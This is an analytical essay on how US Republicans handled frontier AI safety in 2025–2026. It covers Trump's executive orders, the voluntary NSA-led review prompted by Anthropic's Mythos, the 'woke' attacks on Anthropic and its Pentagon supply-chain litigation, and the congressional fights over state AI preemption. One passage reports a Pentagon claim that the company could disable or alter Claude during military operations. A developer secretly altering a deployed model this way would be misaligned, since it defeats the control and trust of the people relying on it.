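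A second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), followed three days later. It called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It also promised to remove barriers to innovation, though Fortune (2025) noted that Trump didn't say which policies he meant. The order required officials to review everything done under Biden's order and drop whatever conflicted with a new policy of "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. That policy did not mention ideological bias, so officials had no explicit political test for deciding which of Biden's measures to keep.

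The White House also reworded the platform's sentence. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) still says that Biden's order "hinders AI innovation", but now says that it "imposes" "onerous and unnecessary government control". The complaint about ideological bias comes later in the document. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump described the repeal as the end of his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

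Of the three decisions, the repeal is the best evidence for the strong version of the claim. It ended a mandatory frontier safety rule along with the equity provisions around it, and the party had named left-wing ideas as one of two reasons. But the other reason could have been enough. If Trump had objected only to the equity provisions, he could have revoked those and kept the safety reports, whereas a dislike of placing duties on developers would explain revoking both. Nobody may have looked closely at the reporting rule while assembling a list of 78 items. Trump and his party never explained what was wrong with the safety reports in particular.

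### Mythos and the draft order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with financial executives about Mythos, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities.

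Before it had any formal policy, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to its Mythos model on national security grounds, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). It did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. Trump's officials had attacked Anthropic as woke, and that quarrel may explain the difference. If it does, complaints about woke AI made the government stricter with a dangerous model, the opposite of what we would expect if they had weakened Republican support for safety rules.

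Officials disagreed about what should come next. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". On May 13, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that the administration was moving towards testing frontier models, "albeit inconsistently and ambiguously".

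The order drafted that month was much milder than Hassett's idea. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked copy. Most of the draft consisted of instructions for agencies to strengthen their own computer systems. It also proposed a voluntary process for frontier models. A developer could ask whether its model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", with the threshold based on classified tests led by the National Security Agency (NSA). The developer could then give the government access for up to 90 days before release, and let trusted partners use the model to find and repair weaknesses. The drafters wrote that nothing in this section authorised mandatory licensing.

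Little of this was new to the leading companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI already had agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to test models before public release, according to CSIS. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the new process.

### The cancelled signing of May 21

David Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in late March but still attended briefings on the order, where he reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. According to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026), he began to object the night before the signing ceremony. On Thursday morning he called Trump without White House staff knowing. The White House cancelled the signing about three hours before it was due to begin, when some company executives were already flying to Washington.

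The roles of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, are less certain. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied lobbying against the order and wrote that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said Zuckerberg's conversation also came after that decision. According to Semafor, Musk and others appealed to sympathetic officials in the vice president's office and at the National Economic Council, whose own director had proposed licensing.

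Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said that the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would work as a licensing system in practice and slow down releases, and that a future administration could make it mandatory. An unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", that Sacks also "hated" the order, and that it was "just something doomers wanted".

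"Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Sacks also used it that month, saying on his podcast that "AI ideologues or doomers" were exploiting Mythos to "create a permanent new infrastructure in Washington". He accepted that the fears about Mythos were legitimate, but thought government approval was unnecessary because companies were already keeping such models from the public. The word "ideologues" may echo the complaint about ideological bias, but he was objecting to a new bureaucracy. The episode is better evidence for the weak version of the claim, that a hostile label can discredit safety proposals, than for the idea that the label has to be "woke".

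Sacks's fear resembled the Senate Commerce Committee's warning about CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, but the committee expected later officials to turn to censorship, while Sacks expected them to turn to licensing. He could easily have raised censorship too, because secret testing by an intelligence agency would give future officials some leverage over developers. Censorship does not come up in any of these accounts of his intervention.

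Some objections were more practical. A technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury would lead work on software vulnerabilities, which CISA and NIST normally handle. The source also wondered whether a 90-day review would stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

### The order Trump signed on June 2

The cancellation lasted 12 days. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that their models would only become more powerful, so the White House could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend, and on Monday, June 1, Wiles, Bessent and Sacks attended a meeting at the White House. Trump signed the order in private the next day.

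*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gives agencies 60 days to design the review. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, based on their "advanced cyber capabilities". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The partners may get access well before the public does. The order does not mention censorship, ideological bias or woke AI.

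Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The main change was the shorter review. Both versions were narrower than Biden's order.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Draft of May 2026 | Order of June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's part | Must report training, security and test results | May submit a model for review | May submit a model for review |
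| Timing | Continuing reports | Up to 90 days' access before release | Up to 30 days' access before release to other trusted partners |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| Equity provisions | Yes | None reported | None |

Sacks got much of what he wanted. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits him with the 30-day window, limiting the order to advanced models, and keeping the review voluntary when others in the discussions pushed to make it mandatory. The review was already voluntary in the May draft, so on that last point he blocked a stronger requirement. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that he afterwards praised Trump for an order that "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime".

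Frazier and Rozenshtein place Bessent in a faction that took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted the order signed. He got the order, and the Treasury kept the lead on a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The final 30-day review was longer than the 14 days companies had reportedly requested, but much closer to that than to the original 90.

The agencies may struggle to do the work. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026), CISA's staff has fallen from 3,400 to 2,200 under Trump, and CAISI has only 20 to 30 full-time employees. The cuts at CISA are one way the censorship argument could have indirectly weakened frontier safety work, because Republicans had denounced CISA as a censorship agency. But Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute the staff losses to budget cuts and do not connect them to that complaint.

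### How much Mythos changed

Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* argues that Mythos's abilities forced the change. On this view, opponents of regulation had assumed that AI would never become powerful enough to threaten national security. Mythos proved them wrong, and even a president with every reason to side with them had to respond. The article also cites Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, who had long dismissed AI risks but began urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk".

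Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of CSIS read the same order as proof that the accelerationists still prevailed. They stress that the review is voluntary, that most major developers already had testing agreements, and that the order opens with praise for America's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". They doubt the order will change how companies behave.

The two sides agree that Mythos prompted the order but differ over how much the order matters. CSIS has the better case on its immediate effect, since no developer has to do anything new. Transformer has a better case on the direction of policy. In January 2025 Trump repealed a testing rule without replacing it, and 16 months later he told the NSA to measure which models were dangerous. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that any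 mandatory system would need this kind of benchmark. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing before the signing, were less hopeful and called voluntary review the "ceiling" of the administration's policy.

The German Marshall Fund adds a second cause, the midterm elections of November 2026. Nearly twice as many voters had a negative view of AI as a positive one, and shortly before the cancelled signing Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had called for mandatory tests. Worries about the elections may have helped bring Trump back to the order, but they do not explain its contents well. Kahn lists jobs, education and children's mental health among the public's main fears about AI. The order Trump signed instead dealt with software vulnerabilities, which Mythos was good at finding.

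This timing counts against the strong version of the claim, because complaints about woke AI had not gone away by June 2026. Trump had repeated them in an order only six months earlier. The complaints cannot explain why his administration moved towards testing. They might explain why it stopped at a voluntary review, but there are at least three other possible explanations for that limit.

### Competition with China

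Trump gave competition with China as his reason for cancelling the May order, and Sacks made the same argument. In a hypothetical case where Chinese developers were six months behind, a 90-day wait before release would cut the American lead in products on sale by about half, and a 30-day wait would cut it by about a sixth. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that companies that took part would release their models later than those that did not. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had released six models in one recent three-month period, enough to strain CAISI if each needed a long review.

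A company can keep developing its next model while officials examine the current one, so a review delays sales more than research. The May draft also made participation voluntary. Trump could see it as a threat to America's lead only if he also accepted Sacks's argument that companies would feel compelled to take part. That argument was plausible, since even Transformer, which supports regulation, agrees that they "will face immense pressure to comply".

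Rivalry with China can also be a reason for testing. Officials had made a similar argument in the AI Action Plan, and the June order is meant to protect American technology from theft. A government worried about China might well want to examine a model like Mythos, and to do it quickly. The shorter review is consistent with both aims, and CSIS thinks the cut from 90 days to 30 was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and those worried about losing the lead.

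### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying best explains the timing of the May decision. Agencies had negotiated over the order for weeks, and it collapsed within a day after Sacks changed his position. But Trump may not have needed much persuading, since Axios reports that he was "not keen" on the order himself.

AI companies were also divided. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the voluntary review, while Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies compete with them, reportedly opposed it. Axios found technology companies "broadly supportive" of testing and guardrails. The executives who told the White House it could not wait forever were lobbying in late May for an order of some kind. Industry pressure therefore helps explain the cancellation, the signing, and the length of the review in between.

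When lobbying Trump, Sacks and his allies reportedly made arguments about China, innovation and licensing rather than censorship, even though Trump had campaigned against left-wing AI and signed an order against it. They presumably chose the arguments most likely to move him, and may have judged that a complaint about censorship would not be credible as an objection to a test of hacking ability.

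There is less evidence about campaign money. CSIS says that political groups were spending millions on the midterms, and Transformer reports that the industry's super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, had begun to endorse regulation after the June order. Neither links spending to Trump's decisions. Kahn describes Musk and Sacks as among a group of Silicon Valley billionaires who had supported Trump's return to office. Their support may explain why they could reach him so easily, but it does not show that he cancelled the order in return for money. Money would more plausibly affect members of Congress, who faced elections.

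### Dislike of regulation

A general dislike of regulation fits all three decisions. The White House called Biden's order "burdensome" when Trump repealed it, a source said Trump "just hates regulation" when he cancelled the May signing, and the June order begins by attacking "overly burdensome regulation". Alone, this dislike would predict no order in June. Combined with the obvious danger from Mythos, it predicts roughly what happened, which was an order that responded to the danger but placed no duty on any company.

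A rough comparison of Biden's testing rule with the 2026 proposals suggests that compulsion was the main obstacle to testing. Biden's rule came in the same document as equity provisions, so Republicans could object to it as left-wing. The 2026 proposals had no such provisions, came from Trump's own officials, and followed a demonstration of the danger. If the link with left-wing ideas had been the main obstacle, removing it should have made a mandatory rule much easier to accept. But Trump at first rejected even a voluntary 90-day review, and the order he then signed ruled out mandatory licensing. The comparison is imperfect because Biden required reports, while the 2026 proposals concerned access before release. Three years of complaints about AI censorship may also have made Republicans more suspicious of any government role.

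A defender of the strong version could answer that dislike of regulation and fear of censorship are hard to separate. Transformer quotes Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist whose 2023 essay helped spread the censorship argument, as warning that AI regulation would "impose tyranny". For people who think this way, requiring a licence to release a model may look like requiring a licence to speak. Some of the investors who opposed the May order may have thought this way, but Trump and Sacks did not make this argument.

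The White House did not oppose every rule. In May, Semafor reported that the White House had given OpenAI a "green light" to seek regulation from the states, despite Trump's December order against state AI laws. In September 2026, Kight, Nichols and Santaliz reported that Trump remained less willing than Senator Thune to see Congress act.

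## The charge that Anthropic is a woke company

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, called Anthropic and the laws it supported "woke". Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude and had endorsed California's SB 53. Four months later Trump also called the company woke when he ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude.

The label could hurt frontier safety rules through guilt by association. A Republican legislator who considers Anthropic left-wing may reject a bill because Anthropic supports it, without looking at what the bill requires. This could happen even if the bill has nothing to do with political speech.

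### What Sacks said

The quarrel began when Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a talk on his blog. He described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building. Sacks answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies shaping rules in their own favor, for instance by making them too costly for smaller rivals. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

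Sacks used the word "woke" about a week later, after Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Sacks's reply, in which he called Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Sacks then wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's plan to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic-run states such as California. 404 Media takes this to mean SB 53 and Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium, a proposal in Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years.

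In this sentence, Sacks treats "Woke AI" as a kind of regulation, which combines two charges that need different evidence. One could check whether Claude is politically biased by asking Claude and its rivals the same questions, but checking the lobbying charge would require looking at who pays for the laws Anthropic supports. In the posts 404 Media quotes, Sacks gave no example of a slanted answer from Claude and named no provision of SB 53 that would make a model left-wing. He had already complained about Anthropic's lobbying before he added the word "woke" in an argument with a Democratic donor, and that complaint made sense without the word.

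### How Amodei replied

In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Anthropic's chief executive answered the two charges separately (Amodei, 2025). He said that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He preferred a single federal standard but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He also pointed out that the Senate had voted down the moratorium 99 to 1, so nearly every Republican senator had taken Anthropic's side.

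Amodei overstated the exemption slightly, because smaller frontier developers must still report critical incidents. But few start-ups train models large enough to be covered, and the heavier duties fall on Anthropic itself, so the law is a poor way to crush small competitors. Safety bills made up only about 1% of the AI bills that MultiState counted in 2025, so if Anthropic's influence was on those bills, it can't have been "principally responsible" for most state AI legislation. Sacks had better grounds for suspecting self-interest. As 404 Media notes, many of the industry's critics also think that warnings about powerful AI help make the companies building it look valuable.

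Amodei cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than those of most other major developers. He also cited a Stanford study in which users rated many competing models as more slanted. These comparisons are evidence against the claim that Claude is unusually biased, but they do not show that it is neutral, and Amodei conceded that no model is fully balanced in every reply. Even if Claude leaned strongly left, that would not be evidence that SB 53 imposed left-wing views on anyone.

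### The dispute with the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute was about a contract. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had accepted these limits, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

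That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin, gives Amodei's reasons for keeping them. He argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

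On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Biden had used the same law to make developers report safety tests. On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

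The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs" who he said were trying to dictate how the military fights. He told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of putting "Silicon Valley ideology" above American lives. He also accused it of hiding behind the rhetoric of "effective altruism", a philanthropic movement in which many people work on preventing AI catastrophes. That accusation was the closest either man came to discussing frontier safety. Neither post mentioned Claude's political answers, SB 53 or any other AI regulation.

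"Woke" now referred to a company that set conditions on its military customers. "Safety" had also taken on another meaning, since Anthropic defended its conditions as limits on what Claude could safely do. These conditions restricted what the government could do with a developer's product, unlike frontier safety rules, which are duties a government places on developers. A Republican could therefore side with Hegseth on the military conditions and still want Anthropic to publish a safety plan.

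### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, had justified it in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Because Hegseth used two laws, Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

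| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | March 26: measures suspended | April 8: suspension refused |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |
| National security risk | Designation arbitrary and outside the law's definition | Enough support for the Pentagon's conclusion |
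| Constitution | Retaliation for protected speech; no fair process | No limit exceeded |

Lin found the government's case weak. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude once the military was running it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. Its remaining argument was that officials did not trust Anthropic, and Lin concluded that they had punished the company for criticising them in public. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract on March 4, the day after the designation, saying "we are very close here".

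The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon much more latitude. In April, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

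Both rulings stand, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's decision stops the administration from cutting Anthropic off from the rest of the government. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

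### Why officials turned on the company

The courts and the parties disagree about what caused the designation, and only one explanation involves frontier safety rules. The government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that officials acted only when it refused to drop its limits. The D.C. Circuit judges likewise called the refusal the "impetus" in their April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin thought the company's public criticism was decisive, and treated Trump's use of the word "woke" and Hegseth's use of "ideology" as evidence that officials were punishing a viewpoint.

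Amodei gave a third explanation in a leaked memo to his staff. He wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company supported AI regulation, had held to its two limits and had not supported Trump. If he was right about regulation, the government punished a company partly for backing safety rules, and other companies might hesitate to back them. But he was an angry party to the dispute, and the timing fits the government's account better. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and kept its military contracts, then lost them within a day of its final refusal.

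Business rivalries also make it harder to tell why officials called Anthropic woke. Sacks was a technology investor. Hoffman had just criticized xAI, Elon Musk's company and a competitor of Anthropic, writing of bots that "sometimes go full-fascist", and when Sacks attacked Hoffman, Musk replied "Indeed". OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the break with Anthropic, and Amodei dismissed that deal's safety terms as "safety theater" in his memo. Party politics mattered too, and a headline in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* refers to Anthropic's "Democratic ties". Officials might have called Anthropic woke even if it had never taken a position on SB 53.

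The administration also went back to working with the company it had called woke. After Lin's March ruling, it removed the labels and let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss collaboration. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. By June the NSA was reportedly using it for offensive cyber operations, possibly with Anthropic staff working inside the agency, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. An official who believed the company was unpatriotic could still want its best model. But the government evidently dealt with Anthropic when it needed something, despite the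 label, which makes it harder to believe that the label alone would decide a vote on a safety bill.

### Whether the label cost safety rules Republican support

Direct evidence of guilt by association would be a Republican who favoured a safety bill and turned against it after learning that Anthropic supported it. Sacks is the clearest example of an official attacking a safety law by attacking its supporter, but he already opposed most state AI regulation. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that he later praised New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, for bringing her state's frontier safety bill closer to SB 53. That praise would be odd if he considered SB 53 a vehicle for woke AI. He presented Hochul's changes as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, which suggests that the patchwork was the objection he cared about.

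Republicans disagreed over a similar bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, modelled his HB 286 on SB 53 and was still promoting it months after Sacks tied the California law to woke AI. On February 12, 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable" and went against "the Administration's AI Agenda". The letter, as Model Republic quotes it, does not mention Anthropic or political bias. It also came two weeks before Trump's outburst, so the Pentagon dispute cannot explain it.

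At least one Republican still supported the approach that Anthropic favoured after Trump's attack. In June 2026, more than three months later, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft federal bill with a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan. It combined transparency rules similar to those in California's SB 53 with regular outside audits, which go further than anything in that law. Transformer reports that Republican leaders in the House were sceptical, and that some senior Republicans thought the bill did too little to override state laws. Their reported objection did not concern which companies might like the bill.

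Money from Anthropic was available to Republicans as well as Democrats. The Public First network, which Anthropic backs, planned to spend on behalf of Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican. The plan shows that Anthropic's allies saw some use in supporting a Republican. It doesn't show that Hern agreed with them about safety rules, because Leading the Future, an accelerationist group that wants the opposite, also planned to spend on his behalf.

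These examples show that some Republicans were willing to support Anthropic-style rules after the attacks, but not how many would have done so if Sacks and Trump had said nothing. A pollster could test the effect of the "woke" label by describing SB 53 to three random groups of Republicans. The first would hear only the description, the second would also hear that Anthropic had endorsed the bill, and the third would hear about the endorsement and that Trump had called the company woke. If support were lower only in the third group, the label would be the cause. If support were equally low in the second and third groups, the cause might be distrust of any large AI company that asks for regulation.

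Conservatives and libertarians also divided over the lawsuit. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the government. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation supported Anthropic, as did Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan. But Ball did not support government testing. When Trump signed the voluntary review of frontier models in June, Ball called it a mistake and warned that it was preparing the way for a "model licensing regime".

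## How Republicans in Congress acted on state bans and federal safety bills

Since the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress have considered whether to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws and whether to pass federal rules for frontier AI. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping the states. By late September 2026, several Republicans had sponsored federal rules for frontier AI, but neither chamber had voted on them.

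### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans wrote the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its part of the bill, including the moratorium, 29 to 24. The House passed the whole bill later that month with only Republican votes. That vote is weak evidence of what Republicans thought of AI, because by then a member could oppose the moratorium only by voting against the tax cuts as well.

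The Senate has a stricter rule for such bills, the Byrd Rule, which bars provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium to comply, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Under his version, a state that wanted additional funds from a federal broadband programme would have to agree to a "temporary pause" on its AI rules. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted this version.

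Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that four Republican senators spoke against it from the start. One of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, planned an amendment to remove it.

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the proposed pause from ten years to five and to let states keep laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness (Axios, 2025). But a state would have to prove that even these laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and this clause in particular drew objections (Axios, 2025). For example, if a state required chatbot companies to check every user's age to protect children, a company could still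 argue in court that the checks cost too much.

Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after striking it. She joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in sponsoring an amendment to remove the whole provision. The amendment passed 99 to 1 during a 27-hour voting session. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it. The Senate then passed the rest of the budget bill by a single vote.

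### Why Republican opponents objected

Blackburn spoke mainly about children and artists. She told the Senate that Congress "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology". She listed bills on privacy and digital copies of performers that it had failed to pass, and said the states had acted instead. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin argued more directly for states' rights. "Let the states experiment," he said, in a remark collected by Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia called the moratorium a "poison pill" and threatened to vote against the budget bill if the Senate sent it back with the provision in it.

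The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, distrusted the AI companies. *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a list from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, quotes Heritage's warning that the moratorium would override state efforts to curb "Big Tech's worst abuses". Heritage also wanted states to be free to protect "working families" from economic disruption, the closest it came to an argument about jobs. A writer at the conservative site RedState complained that Meta had trained a model on a database of pirated books and that states would lose the power to respond under the moratorium.

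Censorship also came up, but as a reason to let states regulate. Florida and Texas had passed laws to stop social media platforms from suppressing political speech. The conservative activist Mike Davis warned on Steve Bannon's programme that under a ten-year moratorium AI companies "can just ignore those laws". RedState's *Republicans Split on Federal Government's AI Action Plan* (2025) repeats the warning. The fear had some basis. Platforms use automated systems to decide which posts to remove or hide, so a broad pause on state AI rules might have covered laws about those decisions.

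Some conservatives thought the five-year version was even worse. NewsBusters' *AI Race Continues* (2025) calls it a "one-way ratchet" that would nearly nullify state laws against censorship by AI companies but keep state rules that encouraged it, such as those that left-wing politicians were promoting in New York.

In his December 2025 order, Trump argued nearly the opposite, that federal law should override state laws because some of them put ideological bias into AI models. Davis wanted states to protect conservatives from technology companies, while Trump wanted to shield those companies from state laws. A Republican who believed every complaint about woke AI could therefore support or oppose state regulation, depending on whether they were thinking of Texas or Colorado. The strong version of the causal claim requires that the censorship argument consistently pushed Republicans against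 regulation, but it did not do so in the summer of 2025.

The argument probably moved few votes in either direction. NewsBusters was pleased that the five-year version had failed, but conceded that this was "seemingly not for pro-free speech purposes". Blackburn's wording is harder to interpret. She said the deal would protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals" when she accepted it, but a day later she rejected it, saying it could let Big Tech exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". The deal had no exemption for anti-censorship laws on either day, so its terms cannot explain why she added "conservatives". Critics may have persuaded her, or she may have wanted to reassure Republican voters about a vote against Cruz.

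Sen. Marsha Blackburn did not use the word "conservatives" consistently. The headline of her office's press release on the day of the vote, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), mentions only Tennessee's creators and children. Six days later, she published an article calling the result a win for "Children, Creators, and Conservatives".

### How much the 99 votes mean

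Many of the Republican senators who joined the 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium on state AI regulation did not want states to regulate AI. The compromise had already collapsed, so the provision had no chance of surviving, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes a report in The Hill in which he conceded that a lot of senators did not want to go on record about the moratorium at all. Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and blamed "outside interests" for its failure. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption.

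The vote is even weaker evidence of support for frontier safety rules, given the terms Blackburn first accepted. According to News From The States, the draft compromise still banned state laws that regulate AI models and decision-making systems. It would not have exempted a law like California's SB 53. Blackburn was willing to give up such laws in return for protecting children and artists, and she did not complain about losing them when she withdrew.

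Few other opponents spoke of catastrophic risk either, perhaps partly because they had no frontier safety law to defend. Newsom did not sign SB 53 until September 2025. The vote shows that complaints about woke AI had not made Republicans hostile to every kind of AI regulation. It does not show how the same senators would have voted on a bill about weapons and loss of control.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

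Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025 through the annual defence authorisation bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress nearly always passes it. In November Trump backed the ban, writing that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, according to a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF 2026). In the same post he complained that some states were trying to build DEI ideology into AI models, which gave Republicans in Congress a way to justify the ban as a response to woke AI.

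Republicans left the block on state AI laws out of the defense bill, even though Trump had called for it. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that some Republicans had wanted a compromise that let states keep laws protecting children or preventing fraud. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was worried about chatbots that talk to minors. As in July, the exceptions that Republicans asked for did not include laws on catastrophic risk. Hawley, Blackburn and Johnson counted the omission as a small win for states' rights, according to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Split Over AI Rules*. Trump turned to an executive order instead.

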